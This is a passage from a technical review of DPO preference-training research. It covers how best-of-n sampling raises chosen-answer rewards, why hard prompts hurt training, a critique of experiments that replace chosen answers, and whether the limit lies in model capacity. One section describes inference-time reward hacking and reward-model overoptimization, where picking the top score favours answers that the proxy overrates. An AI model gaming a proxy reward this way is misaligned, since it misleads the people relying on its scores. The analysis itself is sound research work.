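The worst of five is a rough stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. With normally distributed rewards, it lies on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean and falls below $\mu-2\sigma$ only about 11% of the time. The worst of 28 would be a closer match. The shortcut works for the Llama models because they are not sensitive to the exact position. When the chosen answer was the highest, the Mistral models scored more than two points lower with a rejected answer at $\mu-\sigma$ than with one at $\mu-2\sigma$, so the worst of a somewhat larger sample might work better for them.

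### How much better the best answer gets

If a prompt's rewards follow a normal distribution, the highest of $n$ rewards is on average $\mu + e_n\sigma$, where

$$e_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz.$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a draw is below $z$. The integrand weights each $z$ by the density of one draw landing there and the other $n-1$ falling below it. By symmetry, the lowest of five samples has mean $\mu - e_5\sigma$, so the average gap between the best of $n$ and the worst of five is $(e_n+e_5)\sigma$.

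| Samples | Best answer above the mean | Gap to the worst of 5 | Gap to the worst of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.16\sigma$ | $2.33\sigma$ | $2.33\sigma$ |
| 20 | $1.87\sigma$ | $3.03\sigma$ | $3.73\sigma$ |
| 60 | $2.32\sigma$ | $3.48\sigma$ | $4.64\sigma$ |
| 200 | $2.75\sigma$ | $3.91\sigma$ | $5.49\sigma$ |
| 400 | $2.97\sigma$ | $4.13\sigma$ | $5.94\sigma$ |

Going from 5 samples to 20 raises the chosen answer by $0.70\sigma$ and widens the gap to the worst of five by 30%, for four times the sampling. For large $n$, $e_n$ grows very slowly, roughly like $\sqrt{2\log n}$. Doubling the best of five's lead over the mean takes about 60 samples, and doubling it again would take more than 300,000.

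The gain in reward units depends on how much a prompt's rewards vary. Xiao, Ye and colleagues plotted Skywork's rewards for 400 answers to each of two random prompts. The rewards had a mean of 11.6 and a standard deviation of 3.7 for the first prompt, and a mean of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 5.4 for the second. Going from 5 samples to 20 would raise the chosen answer's reward by about 2.6 units for the first prompt and 3.8 for the second, so the prompt with the lower mean would gain more in this case.

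The 21 pairings give a rough estimate of how much the extra sampling improves the trained model. Moving the chosen answer from $\mu+\sigma$ to $\mu+2\sigma$, with the rejected one at $\mu-2\sigma$, added between 1.8 and 3.2 points of LC across the four models. If the effect is about linear in that range, the $0.70\sigma$ increase from taking 20 samples instead of 5 would add between 1.3 and 2.3 points when every prompt gets the extra samples. A gain that small could easily go undetected in a single training run.

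Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that a similar limit applies to any way of optimising against a reward model, not only to picking the best sample. In their idealised setting, the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average improvement over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

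$K$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the selected answers depart from what the model would normally write. For the best of $n$ samples it is a little less than $\log n$, which gives the same slow growth as before. $M$ is the number of human comparisons that trained the reward model, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to the prompt, so $pM$ is roughly the number of relevant comparisons. Past a certain $n$, the reward model's training data becomes the limit, and more samples cannot help. With only 20 samples, that should happen only if very few comparisons are relevant to the prompt.

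To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as ground truth and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its labels. The predicted growth with $M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the measured gains.

### When the reward model picks the wrong answer

This arithmetic concerns the reward model's score, and the highest-scoring answer may not be the best one. Picking the maximum of several noisy scores favours answers whose scores are too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

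In its mild form, the curse shrinks the gains from extra sampling but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose that scores and true quality are both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.6. The best-scoring of 5 answers is then on average 0.70 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, and the best-scoring of 20 is 1.12 above. Going from 5 samples to 20 therefore raises true quality by an average of 0.42 standard deviations, while the top score rises by 0.70.

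In severe cases, sampling more responses makes the selected one worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) first measured this systematically, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. With both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score rose and then fell as optimisation against a second, imperfect reward model increased. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. They call the rise and fall inevitable, but their theorem also allows quality to keep improving as $n$ grows.

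Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out when the fall happens for problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose that right answers have a mean score of $\mu_c$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$, and that wrong ones have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, small samples favour the right answers and large ones favour the wrong. The top wrong answer catches up with the top right one at about

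$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

The crossing point depends heavily on the reward model's quality. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, it comes at about 7 samples if right answers score one unit higher on average, and at about 3,000 if they score two units higher. The formula also leaves out how rare right answers are. On a prompt the model nearly always gets wrong, wrong answers have many more chances to get the top score, so the crossing should come at fewer samples.

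Yano and colleagues then used six public reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a maths or programming problem with a model that answered it. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. As $n$ grew, the accuracy of the selected answer often lagged further behind a perfect selector's, and in some settings the selected answer became less accurate.

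Picking the best answer from more samples can lower accuracy substantially. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) had a small Llama model answer grade-school maths problems and picked the best answers with an older public reward model. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Penalising unusual answers reduced the fall. A small network learned to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers, and a large prediction error marked an answer as unusual. On the harder tasks, ignoring the reward and picking the most ordinary of the 512 answers gave 22.1%, better than any combination of reward and penalty reported for those tasks.

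In theory, how serious this is depends on whether the goal is true reward or win rate. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) constructs cases in which the shortfall in true reward grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ times the reward model's error. For win rate, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-$n$ selection is optimal if $n$ is well tuned, though too large an $n$ can still do harm.

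Over-optimising the chosen answer seems to have been a minor problem for DPO on UltraFeedback. Llama-3-8B-Instruct still scored well on AlpacaEval when its chosen answers were the ones ArmoRM scored highest out of 400. But AlpacaEval's judge is also a language model and may share some of ArmoRM's biases, and a good average over a dataset could hide poor results on its hardest prompts.

### Answers the model never samples

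The normal distribution also overstates the benefit of best-of-$n$ selection because it has no upper limit. It implies that a large enough sample will contain an answer of any desired quality, but a model that lacks a fact or a method may never produce a good answer.

If each sample has probability $q$ of being good, at least one of $n$ is good with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. Going from 5 samples to 20 raises this from 67% to 99% when $q = 0.2$, from 5% to 18% when $q = 0.01$, and from 0.5% to 2% when $q = 0.001$. Extra sampling therefore helps most on prompts the model can already sometimes answer well. On the rest, the chosen response is usually still bad, though slightly better than it would be with fewer samples.

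DPO cannot easily make up for a good answer that is missing from the training pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the DPO loss does not directly raise the probability of such an answer. The answer can become more likely only indirectly, through what the model learns from other answers and prompts.

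## The direct test: better chosen responses on only the hardest prompts

DPO gained only a few points even when Xiao, Ye and colleagues gave every prompt extra samples. Hard prompts might benefit more, because their chosen answers have the most room to improve. Xiao, Kim and colleagues tested this directly. They suspected that models learn little from hard prompts because the answers labelled "chosen" tend to be poor. If so, better chosen answers in those pairs should raise the trained model's score.

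### Replacing the chosen answers

They started from their ordinary recipe on Tulu, with five samples for each of the roughly 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then replaced the chosen answers for the hardest 20% of prompts (about 12,000) or the hardest 40% (about 24,000). In two runs, the new chosen answer was the highest-scoring of 20 samples from Tulu itself. In two others, it came from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model with almost nine times as many parameters. Every run still trained on the whole dataset, with the pairs for the easier prompts unchanged.

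A fifth run kept the original pairs and changed only their order, putting easy prompts first and hard ones last (curriculum learning).

| Training data | LC | Raw win rate | Answer length | Change in LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set, original pairs | 34.37 | 36.46 | 2,101 | |
| Original pairs, easy to hard | 33.78 | 34.84 | 2,093 | −0.59 |
| Best of 20 for the hardest 20% | 33.64 | 36.09 | 2,129 | −0.73 |
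| Best of 20 for the hardest 40% | 33.17 | 34.47 | 2,071 | −1.20 |
| 70B answers for the hardest 20% | 34.41 | 38.05 | 2,238 | +0.04 |
| 70B answers for the hardest 40% | 26.08 | 32.96 | 2,659 | −8.29 |

None of the changes raised LC noticeably, and one lowered it by more than eight points. The best result came from using a 70B model's answers as the chosen responses on the hardest 20% of prompts. LC stayed the same, raw win rate rose by 1.6 points, and answers became slightly longer.

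Xiao, Kim and colleagues conclude that these findings "rule out" low-quality chosen answers as the source of the hard-prompt problem, and that the limit is instead the capacity of the model being trained. But ruling out a cause this way requires removing it while changing little else, and then being able to tell whether the problem has gone. The two replacements fall short of this for different reasons.

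Xiao, Kim and colleagues also do not state whether the rejected answer in the best-of-20 runs was the worst of the original five or the worst of all 20. It was probably the worst of the original five, because they cite *Finding the Sweet Spot* for the method, and its recipe keeps the worst of five. They do not report how many answers they sampled from the 70B model for each prompt, or whether they checked that its answer had a higher reward than the rejected one. Without such a check, a few pairs could have had the worse answer marked as chosen.

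### One run per condition

Each row of the table comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between rows may be due to chance. The best evidence in the paper on how much scores vary between runs comes from three Tulu runs on easier prompts, whose LC had a standard deviation of 1.34 points. If the runs in the table vary by the same amount, the difference between any two of them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.34 \approx 1.9$ points from chance alone. A difference then needs to reach about 3.7 points before chance is an unlikely explanation, and only the 8.3-point drop is that large.

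With only three runs, the estimate of the noise is rough. It may also be too high, because the runs used different random samples of prompts as well as different seeds, and each had only a quarter of the data. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) isolates the effect of the seed for two relatives of DPO, using each to train a Mistral model three times on the same settings. The standard deviation of the raw win rate was 1.40 points with one method and 0.48 with the other. Even if the noise in Tulu's runs is half of what the three scores suggest, the two best-of-20 results would be within about 1.3 standard deviations of the baseline.

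The choice of test questions also adds error, which *AlphaPO* (2025) puts at 1.40 points for a raw win rate close to the ones here. All the models in the table answered the same 805 instructions, so comparing them cancels some but not all of this error.

The four results below or level with the baseline are all compared with the same single run on the full set, so they are not four independent failures. If that run happened to score a point above the average for such runs, every alternative would look a point worse than it is.

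The gain that one could reasonably expect from 20 samples is also much smaller than the noise. Extrapolating from the experiments on whole datasets, giving every prompt 20 samples instead of 5 might add 1.3 to 2.3 points of LC. If the benefit is proportional to the share of prompts, improving 40% of them would add 0.5 to 0.9 points, and improving 20% would add half that. The number of runs per condition needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of $\delta$ points, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

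$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. With $s = 1.34$ and $\delta = 0.9$, this comes to about 35 runs of each condition. Xiao, Kim and colleagues had one.

The best-of-20 results are moderate evidence against a complete repair of the hard pairs. If 20 samples had fully repaired them, those pairs would no longer have hurt the model's score, which should then have been at least 36.87, the score after removing the hardest 30% of prompts. The two best-of-20 runs scored 3.2 and 3.7 points below that, a little under two standard deviations. The evidence is slightly weaker than this gap suggests because 36.87 was the best result among several cut-offs. The results are no evidence against a small improvement, since the 95% interval for the effect at 40% runs from about −4.9 to +2.5 points.

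The curriculum run is equally inconclusive, since its LC was only 0.59 points below the baseline. Pang and colleagues found that going from easy to hard beat random order on the same benchmark, but they sorted pairs by the difference between the two answers' scores, whereas Xiao, Kim and colleagues sorted prompts by mean reward. The order may also have acted as mild pruning, because the last prompts have the smallest effect on the weights if the learning rate falls during training, as it does by default in the software Xiao, Kim and colleagues used.

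### How much 20 samples change

The best-of-20 runs are the cleaner of the two tests. The new answers come from Tulu, so they share its usual style, and the trained models' answers were almost the same length as before. A clear rise in LC would therefore have been easy to attribute to the better chosen answers. But the training data changed only slightly, so the lack of a gain is hard to interpret.

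If the original five samples are among the 20, the best of the 20 has a one-in-four chance of being one of those five, in which case the chosen response stays the same. The 20% setting would therefore have changed about 15% of all training pairs, and the 40% setting about 30%.

Where the chosen answer did change, it may not have improved much. The expected gain of about 0.7 standard deviations makes little difference to the reward on prompts where rewards barely vary or the model almost never succeeds. Xiao, Kim and colleagues do not compare the rewards of the old and new chosen answers.

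The test therefore did not measure whether the new chosen answers were better than the old ones. A trial of a blood pressure drug would check that the drug lowered blood pressure before concluding that lowering it does not prevent strokes. Comparing the rewards of the old and new chosen answers would have taken little work, since every answer already had a reward. Having people compare a few hundred of them would have been better still, because the reward model that picked the new answers would tend to overrate them.

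There is another reason to expect little movement in LC. When Xiao, Kim and colleagues removed 30% of all prompts at random, LC fell by only 0.84 points. If losing some 18,000 ordinary pairs has so little effect on the score, a modest improvement to 9,000 or 18,000 hard ones could easily leave no trace. (The raw win rate was more sensitive and fell by three points.)

### What else came with the 70B answers

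Answers from Llama-3-70B-Instruct were probably a much larger improvement. Before DPO, Tulu has an LC of 18.10, while the 70B model has 34.4 on AlpacaEval's public leaderboard. Evaluation settings differ, but a gap that wide must mostly be real. However, ordinary DPO on its own answers also brings Tulu to 34.4, so by the end of training the 70B model was no longer better than Tulu, at least on this benchmark.

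Changing the source changed many things besides quality. Every chosen answer on a hard prompt now came from one model and every rejected answer from another, so Tulu could lower its loss by learning to tell the two models' styles apart.

The lengths suggest that something like this happened. With 70B answers in 40% of the pairs, the trained model's answers averaged 2,659 characters, compared with 1,115 for untrained Tulu on the same instructions. They were also much longer than those of the 70B model it was learning from, which average 1,919 characters on the leaderboard. DPO can overshoot in this way, though imitation normally would not, because DPO pushes the model toward whatever distinguishes the chosen answers from the rejected ones and has no target length at which to stop.

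The low $\beta$ would have made overshooting easier, because a pair keeps much of its original weight in the gradient long after the model has begun to favour the chosen answer. Xiao, Kim and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the learning rate in an initial search and mention no new search for the 70B data. A higher $\beta$ might have limited the damage.

The eight-point drop in LC is partly due to length. The raw win rate fell by only 3.5 points, and the rest of the drop comes from the length correction, which removes the credit that longer answers earn. The correction is also imperfect. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a Llama model trained to obey length limits, whose LC varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. Some of the drop might therefore reflect how LC treats unusually long answers.

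The answers probably also got worse in ways other than length. GPT-4 Turbo tends to prefer longer answers, so a 27% increase in length should have raised the raw win rate, but the rate fell. The fall is about twice the standard deviation expected for the difference between two single runs, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, also found that DPO works better on answers sampled from the model being trained than on answers from elsewhere. In their toy model, with four prompts and ten possible answers, the probability of the chosen answers rose and then fell, while answers that appeared in no training pair became more likely. They argue that this happens later in training when the rejected answers are already likely at the start, as on-policy answers are. But this argument does not fully explain the drop in the 70B runs, where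 the rejected answers were on-policy.

*More is Less* (2025) used the same kind of pair, with a stronger model's answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected, to train models to refuse harmful requests. The training loss fell quickly, but the models resisted attacks poorly, perhaps because they had learned superficial differences between the two sources. Performance on general tasks was about the same however the researchers built the pairs, so these results give no reason to expect mixed sources alone to cause an eight-point loss on a general benchmark like AlpacaEval 2.

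The difference between the two 70B runs is also puzzling. If the harm grew in proportion to the number of replaced answers, the run at 20% should have lost about four points of LC, but it lost none. Noise could explain the mismatch, though that seems somewhat unlikely. Perhaps the style difference dominates training only once it reaches a certain share of the data, or perhaps the run at 40% went wrong. A second run would have helped distinguish these explanations.

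The prompts that made the difference were also not especially hard. The two runs differ only in the prompts between the 20% and 40% marks, and three quarters of those belong to the *easier* set by the definition used elsewhere in the paper, where "hard" means the hardest quarter. Tulu's own best answers to these prompts were probably decent already, so the 70B answers would have improved quality less while changing the style just as much. The one result that clearly exceeds the noise therefore has little to do with whether better chosen answers can help on hard prompts.

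### Comparisons that nobody ran

The most useful missing experiment is training on the improved hard pairs alone. With the original pairs, training Tulu on the hardest quarter of prompts gave an LC score 5.3 points lower than training it on the same number of easier prompts. Repeating the hard-prompt run with better chosen responses would show how much of that gap disappears. There would be no easy pairs to dilute the effect, and by the formula above, one run of each version would have about an 80% chance of detecting a full recovery. Detecting a recovery of one or two points would still take many more runs.

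Giving the same treatment to easier prompts would have provided a control. If taking the best of 20 samples on an equal number of easy prompts also left LC unchanged, the right conclusion would be that 20 samples make little difference to Tulu on any prompts, hard or easy. If LC rose instead, the case that hard prompts resist improvement would be much stronger. For the 70B answers, the matching control would use them on a random 40% of prompts, which would show whether the damage depends on difficulty.

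The researchers could have separated quality from style by taking both answers from the 70B model, or by picking 70B answers close in length to the ones they replaced. They also did not try correcting errors and filling gaps in Tulu's own answers while leaving most of the wording alone, which would have kept the two answers in each pair similar in style.

They measured these five runs only on AlpacaEval 2, which averages over 805 mostly general instructions. A model could get better at the kind of prompt it used to fail and barely change that average. Scoring the trained models' answers to held-out hard UltraFeedback prompts would have tested for such an improvement directly. The researchers used Arena-Hard for their pruning experiments, and its more demanding queries might have revealed a benefit here too.

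All five runs started from Tulu. Mistral-7B-Instruct, the other model with a clear hard-prompt penalty, might have made a more sensitive test, since its LC varied by only half a point across three runs on easier prompts. But with so few runs, the small variation could be luck, and *Learning Where It Matters* reports more variation across seeds in a similar Mistral model.

They also did not vary the loss, and DPO may be a poor way to learn from a good answer to a hard prompt. Pang and colleagues trained a Llama model by imitation on the chosen answers from 7,387 pairs with small score gaps and used DPO for the rest. LC reached 14.42, compared with 9.37 for DPO on everything (GPT-4.1 was the judge, so these numbers are not comparable with Tulu's). The benefit depended on how many pairs were used for imitation, and extending it to 18,653 pairs cut LC to 6.48. Pairs with small gaps don't necessarily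 have hard prompts, but the same approach could be tried on hard prompts with improved answers.

Sampling 15 more answers for each of the hardest 40% of prompts adds about 366,000 answers, more than the 305,000 in the whole original recipe, and any improvement was too small to see. Dropping the hard prompts instead saves computing time and scored higher. The 70B run at 40% is more concerning, because the trained model ended up worse than it would have been with its own chosen answers, even though the 24,000 it was given came from a model that started out far better.

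## Whether the limit is the capacity of the model being trained

When better chosen answers failed to raise Tulu's score, Xiao, Kim and colleagues concluded that the hard prompts were beyond the model's capacity. If so, improving the chosen answers won't help, and developers should drop those prompts or start from a more capable model. But "capacity" can mean the number of parameters, which limits what a network can represent and which further training doesn't change, or the skill the model has acquired so far, which further training can improve.

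### Two models of the same size

The capacity explanation came from a comparison with a third model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training on the hardest quarter of prompts raised its LC from 23.75 to 34.31, and training on the same number of easier prompts raised it to 34.76 on average. The 0.45-point difference is smaller than the spread among the three runs on easier prompts, which scored between 34.45 and 35.25.

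Xiao, Kim and colleagues attribute this to Llama's greater capacity. But both models began as Llama 3.1 8B, so they have the same number of parameters, architecture and pretraining. They differ only in their later training. Tulu had supervised fine-tuning, while Meta put the Instruct model through several rounds of both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Parameter count therefore cannot explain why hard prompts hurt Tulu so much more.

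| Model | LC before DPO | Answer length before DPO | LC advantage of easier prompts over hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 18.10 | 1,115 | 5.30 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 17.63 | 1,594 | 2.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.75 | 1,972 | 0.45 |

Skill doesn't explain the pattern well either. Mistral is an older model whose LC before DPO was slightly lower than Tulu's, yet hard prompts hurt it half as much. Answer length fits the pattern better. Tulu wrote the shortest answers, so it had the most to gain from learning to write fuller ones, and easier prompts lengthened its answers far more than hard ones did. LC adjusts for length, but any useful detail in a longer answer can still raise the score. With only three models, though, any given property has a one-in-six chance of matching their order by coincidence.

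A more basic problem with the comparison is that each model trained on its own answers, so replacing Tulu with Llama changed both the training pairs and the model learning from them. The best of five Llama answers to a hard prompt is probably better than the best of five from Tulu. Llama may therefore have handled hard prompts because its chosen responses were better, an explanation that Xiao, Kim and colleagues later say they have ruled out.

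### Difficulty as loss on held-out pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, make a fuller case that some preference data exceeds a model's capacity. They measure the difficulty of a pair rather than a prompt, by how badly a model trained on other pairs predicts which answer is the chosen one:

$$\mathrm{VL}(x,y_w,y_l) = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_{\hat\theta}(x,y_w) - \hat r_{\hat\theta}(x,y_l)\big).$$

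This validation loss is the ordinary DPO loss, computed with the weights $\hat\theta$ of a model that never trained on the pair. A loss of 0.69 means the model scores the two answers equally, and a higher loss means it scores the rejected one higher.

Gao and colleagues began with a more direct measure, the "learned step", which is the training step after which a model reliably favours the chosen answer in a held-out pair. They tracked 300 pairs through 40 runs, using four models and ten different training subsets for each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time. Computing the learned step requires testing the model after every update, so they switched to validation loss, which takes far less computation and had a correlation of about 0.93 with the learned step.

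Their method, Selective DPO, uses validation loss to decide which pairs to keep:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves and train a model on each half with ordinary DPO. Do this three times, which gives six models.
2. Score every pair with the three models that did not train on it, and average the losses.
3. Keep the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss.
4. Train the original SFT model on those pairs with DPO, from easiest to hardest.

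The six models together take as much training as three passes over the whole dataset, and the final model trains on half the data. Selective DPO therefore needs about three and a half times the training of one ordinary DPO run.

On UltraFeedback, switching from ordinary DPO to Selective DPO raised the LC of a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model from 15.1 to 27.1, and that of a Llama 3 8B model from 18.2 to 24.9. Gao and colleagues took the ordinary DPO scores from an earlier paper, so the runs may differ in more than their data. But they also compared the two methods under the same training recipe, with ArmoRM as the judge, and training on easy pairs scored higher for all four models on both datasets. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the benefit came mainly from leaving out the hard ones.

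Some of the improvement comes from longer answers. Mistral's raw win rate rose by 16.4 points but its LC win rate by only 12.0, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. Pang and colleagues later tested Selective DPO with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Llama 3 8B had a much higher raw win rate with Selective DPO than with ordinary DPO (30.43 against 16.77), but a slightly lower LC win rate (8.85 against 9.37). Mistral's LC win rate was also lower (3.91 against 5.14). So the large gain in LC win rate may depend on the choice of judge.

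Leaving out hard pairs also lowered Mistral's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, to 14.48, compared with 30.40 after ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues say this happened because maths is common among the hard pairs and because the model often gave the right answer in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.58. Such a large recovery from a small change suggests that format was much of the problem.

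### Hard pairs and bad pairs

A high validation loss shows that a pair's label is hard to predict from the rest of the dataset. The model may lack a skill the pair requires, but the label may also be wrong, or it may favour a style that is marked as worse in most other pairs. Gao and colleagues tested three alternatives to the capacity explanation, using Mistral and a dataset of about 7,000 pairs.

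To test for wrong labels, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still dropped when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. But reversing every label helps only if most of them are wrong. If a share $m$ of the labels is wrong, the share of right labels minus the share of wrong ones is $1-2m$ before the swap and $2m-1$ after it. With 30% wrong labels, the swap changes this difference from a useful +0.4 to a harmful −0.4. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a large minority of the labels are wrong, or that in some pairs neither answer is better.

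A more selective correction on UltraFeedback reversed only the labels that were wrong according to ArmoRM. It raised LC from 15.1 to 15.4 for Mistral and from 18.2 to 19.1 for Llama. This is better evidence that wrong labels matter little, although it depends on ArmoRM identifying them correctly.

The researchers also considered whether moving from easy pairs to hard ones made the model forget what it had learned. Mixing random pairs into every batch did not help, and neither did raising or lowering the learning rate.

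The examples Gao and colleagues print suggest that the chosen answers in hard pairs may well be poor. In the three easiest pairs, the chosen answer is plain and the rejected one is full of giggling and bouncing. Among the three hardest, one prompt asks whether a statement about World Cup tickets follows from a short text. The rejected answer is "Yes.", while the chosen answer begins "Oh my gosh!" and rambles about passports. Another prompt asks only for punctuation, but the chosen answer adds a long description of a ferry route. Gao and colleagues say that the hardest pairs are likely to be mislabelled, to differ in style from the rest or to involve complex concepts.

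Better chosen responses could fix pairs like these. A plain, correct answer to the World Cup question would give the model a good response to imitate, and an eight-billion-parameter model could certainly produce one. Pairs nearer the 60% mark look more like a test of ability, because their labels are correct and the tasks involve adding large numbers or translating from Japanese into Filipino. A handful of examples can't show how common each kind of pair is, and Gao and colleagues did not try improving the chosen responses for either kind.

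### Larger models and harder pairs

The best evidence for a capacity limit comes from models that differ mainly in size. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the dataset of 7,000 pairs, sorted from easy to hard. They fitted a parabola to each model's win rates, as judged by ArmoRM, and took its peak as the best share of the data to use. From the smallest model to the largest, the peaks were at 63.7%, 71.2% and 81.3%, so larger models benefited from a larger share of the hard pairs.

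This is what the capacity explanation predicts, and with ten runs per model, the result is less likely to be due to chance than most in this research. But larger models may instead be less affected by bad pairs. Testing still larger models could separate the two explanations. The best share should eventually reach 100% if all the hard pairs are valid but too hard for small models to learn from, and level off below that if some of them are bad. The best share rose by about eight percentage points with each doubling in model size, so it would reach 100% at around 70 billion parameters if each doubling kept adding the same amount.

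The limit also seems to depend only partly on the individual model. Pairs that were easy for a small Qwen model were usually easy for a larger one. A 7B model still benefited from a ranking made by 3B models, though slightly less than from its own.

In experiments with a perfect reward model, Wibisono and colleagues also found that pairs with a wide reward gap had a particularly large advantage for smaller base models. Wide-gap pairs worked better for DPO, for training reward models and for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. But a model of any size can learn little from two nearly equal answers, so only the extra advantage of wide-gap pairs for small models is evidence about capacity.

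### Three meanings of "hard"

These studies measure different things, even though they seem to support one another, and a better chosen response affects each measure differently. Suppose a prompt with a low mean reward has a chosen answer that scores 4 and a rejected one that scores 3, and someone replaces the chosen answer with one that scores 7.

| Measure of difficulty | What it describes | Effect of the better chosen response |
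|---|---|---|
| Low mean reward (Xiao, Kim and colleagues) | A prompt, for a given model | None, if the prompt keeps its original score |
| High validation loss (Gao and colleagues) | A pair, relative to the rest of the dataset | Difficulty may fall or rise |
| Small reward gap (Wibisono and colleagues) | A pair, as a reward model scores it | Difficulty falls by definition |

The reward gap grows from 1 to 4, so the pair becomes easier in Wibisono and colleagues' sense. Training on the new pair should work better if the wide gap itself makes a pair useful. Their result doesn't establish that it does, because they selected pairs without altering them. Pairs that start with a wide gap may also have clearer prompts or more familiar subjects, and a new chosen answer changes neither.

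Replacing the pair doesn't change the prompt's mean reward, which comes from ten answers the model gave before anyone built the pair. The prompt therefore stays in the hardest quartile even if the new pair is excellent. Mean reward is convenient for choosing which prompts to repair, but it can't be used to check whether the repair worked.

Validation loss would probably fall if the new answer were better in the ways that chosen answers elsewhere in the dataset tend to be better, but it could rise if the new answer were correct and short in a dataset where the chosen answer is usually the longer one. It can also fall for a bad reason. In the run with 70B answers for 40% of the prompts, for example, a model trained on half of the data could have learned to recognise the 70B model's style, which would have lowered the loss on the replaced pairs even though that run went badly.

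Gao and colleagues compared validation loss with answer length and with reward gaps from ArmoRM and GPT-4, and found that it corresponds only weakly to them. Difficult pairs tended to have longer answers and more negative reward gaps, but the easy, medium and difficult groups overlapped heavily on every measure. We can therefore infer little about prompts with a low mean reward from a finding that pairs with high validation loss exceed a model's capacity.

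Even two measures based on the gap between the same two answers can disagree. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the gap in quality according to a reward model with the gap according to the model being trained, based on how likely it was to write each answer. They ranked pairs by the size of the first gap minus the size of the second, so a pair ranks highly if the first is large and the second is small. Training on the top 40% of pairs gave an LC 2.5 points higher than training on a random 40% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 6.2 points higher for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They mainly used SimPO, a close relative of DPO that needs no reference model.

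This suggests that a pair can be very useful when the model cannot yet tell its two answers apart, if one really is much better. A better chosen response can turn a weak pair into a useful one by widening the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers. A chosen response from another model may not have this effect, because the model being trained may assign it a much lower probability than its own answer. The pair would then score lower under Huang, Wu and colleagues' method, which ranks a pair lower when the model strongly prefers either answer.

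### Testing the capacity explanation

If hard pairs exceed a model's capacity, training on only the hardest ones should be almost useless. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* comes close to testing this. Qi, Xu and Jin kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap, as measured by another Llama model already trained with DPO. The DPO loss rises as this gap shrinks, so these pairs had the highest loss, which makes the selection nearly the reverse of Selective DPO. On UltraFeedback, Tulu reached an LC of 18.41 with these pairs, 18.44 with the full dataset and 17.53 with a random tenth. On another dataset, the scores were 20.56, 18.13 and 19.60, in the same order.

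The gains over random selection are only about a point, but the hard pairs were clearly of some use to an eight-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues' result may still hold, because the model that selected the pairs had learned from different data and would have ranked them differently. Qi, Xu and Jin's explanation for their gains, that pairs with a small implicit gap produce larger gradients, is weaker. That gap is computed from the model that selected the pairs, whereas Tulu begins training with the same weight of 0.5 on every pair.

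Changing the training method should not help much if the model lacks capacity. Yet Pang and colleagues got a benefit from pairs with small score gaps when they trained the same model to imitate the chosen answers instead of using DPO. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes another case, in which ordinary DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17 on pairs of synonyms, where there was no real preference to learn. A version that requires less separation between similar answers reached 0.003. The weaker requirement makes a low loss easier to reach, but a bigger model would have had no more reason to prefer one synonym to the other.

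*DA-DPO* (2026) reports that LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an image-and-text model, learned little from hard pairs, and attributes this to limited capacity. But adjusting DPO for the difficulty of each pair narrowed the gap between easy and hard pairs in the same model. The gap could have narrowed partly because the model learned more slowly from easy pairs, but the result shows that the gap depends on more than model size.

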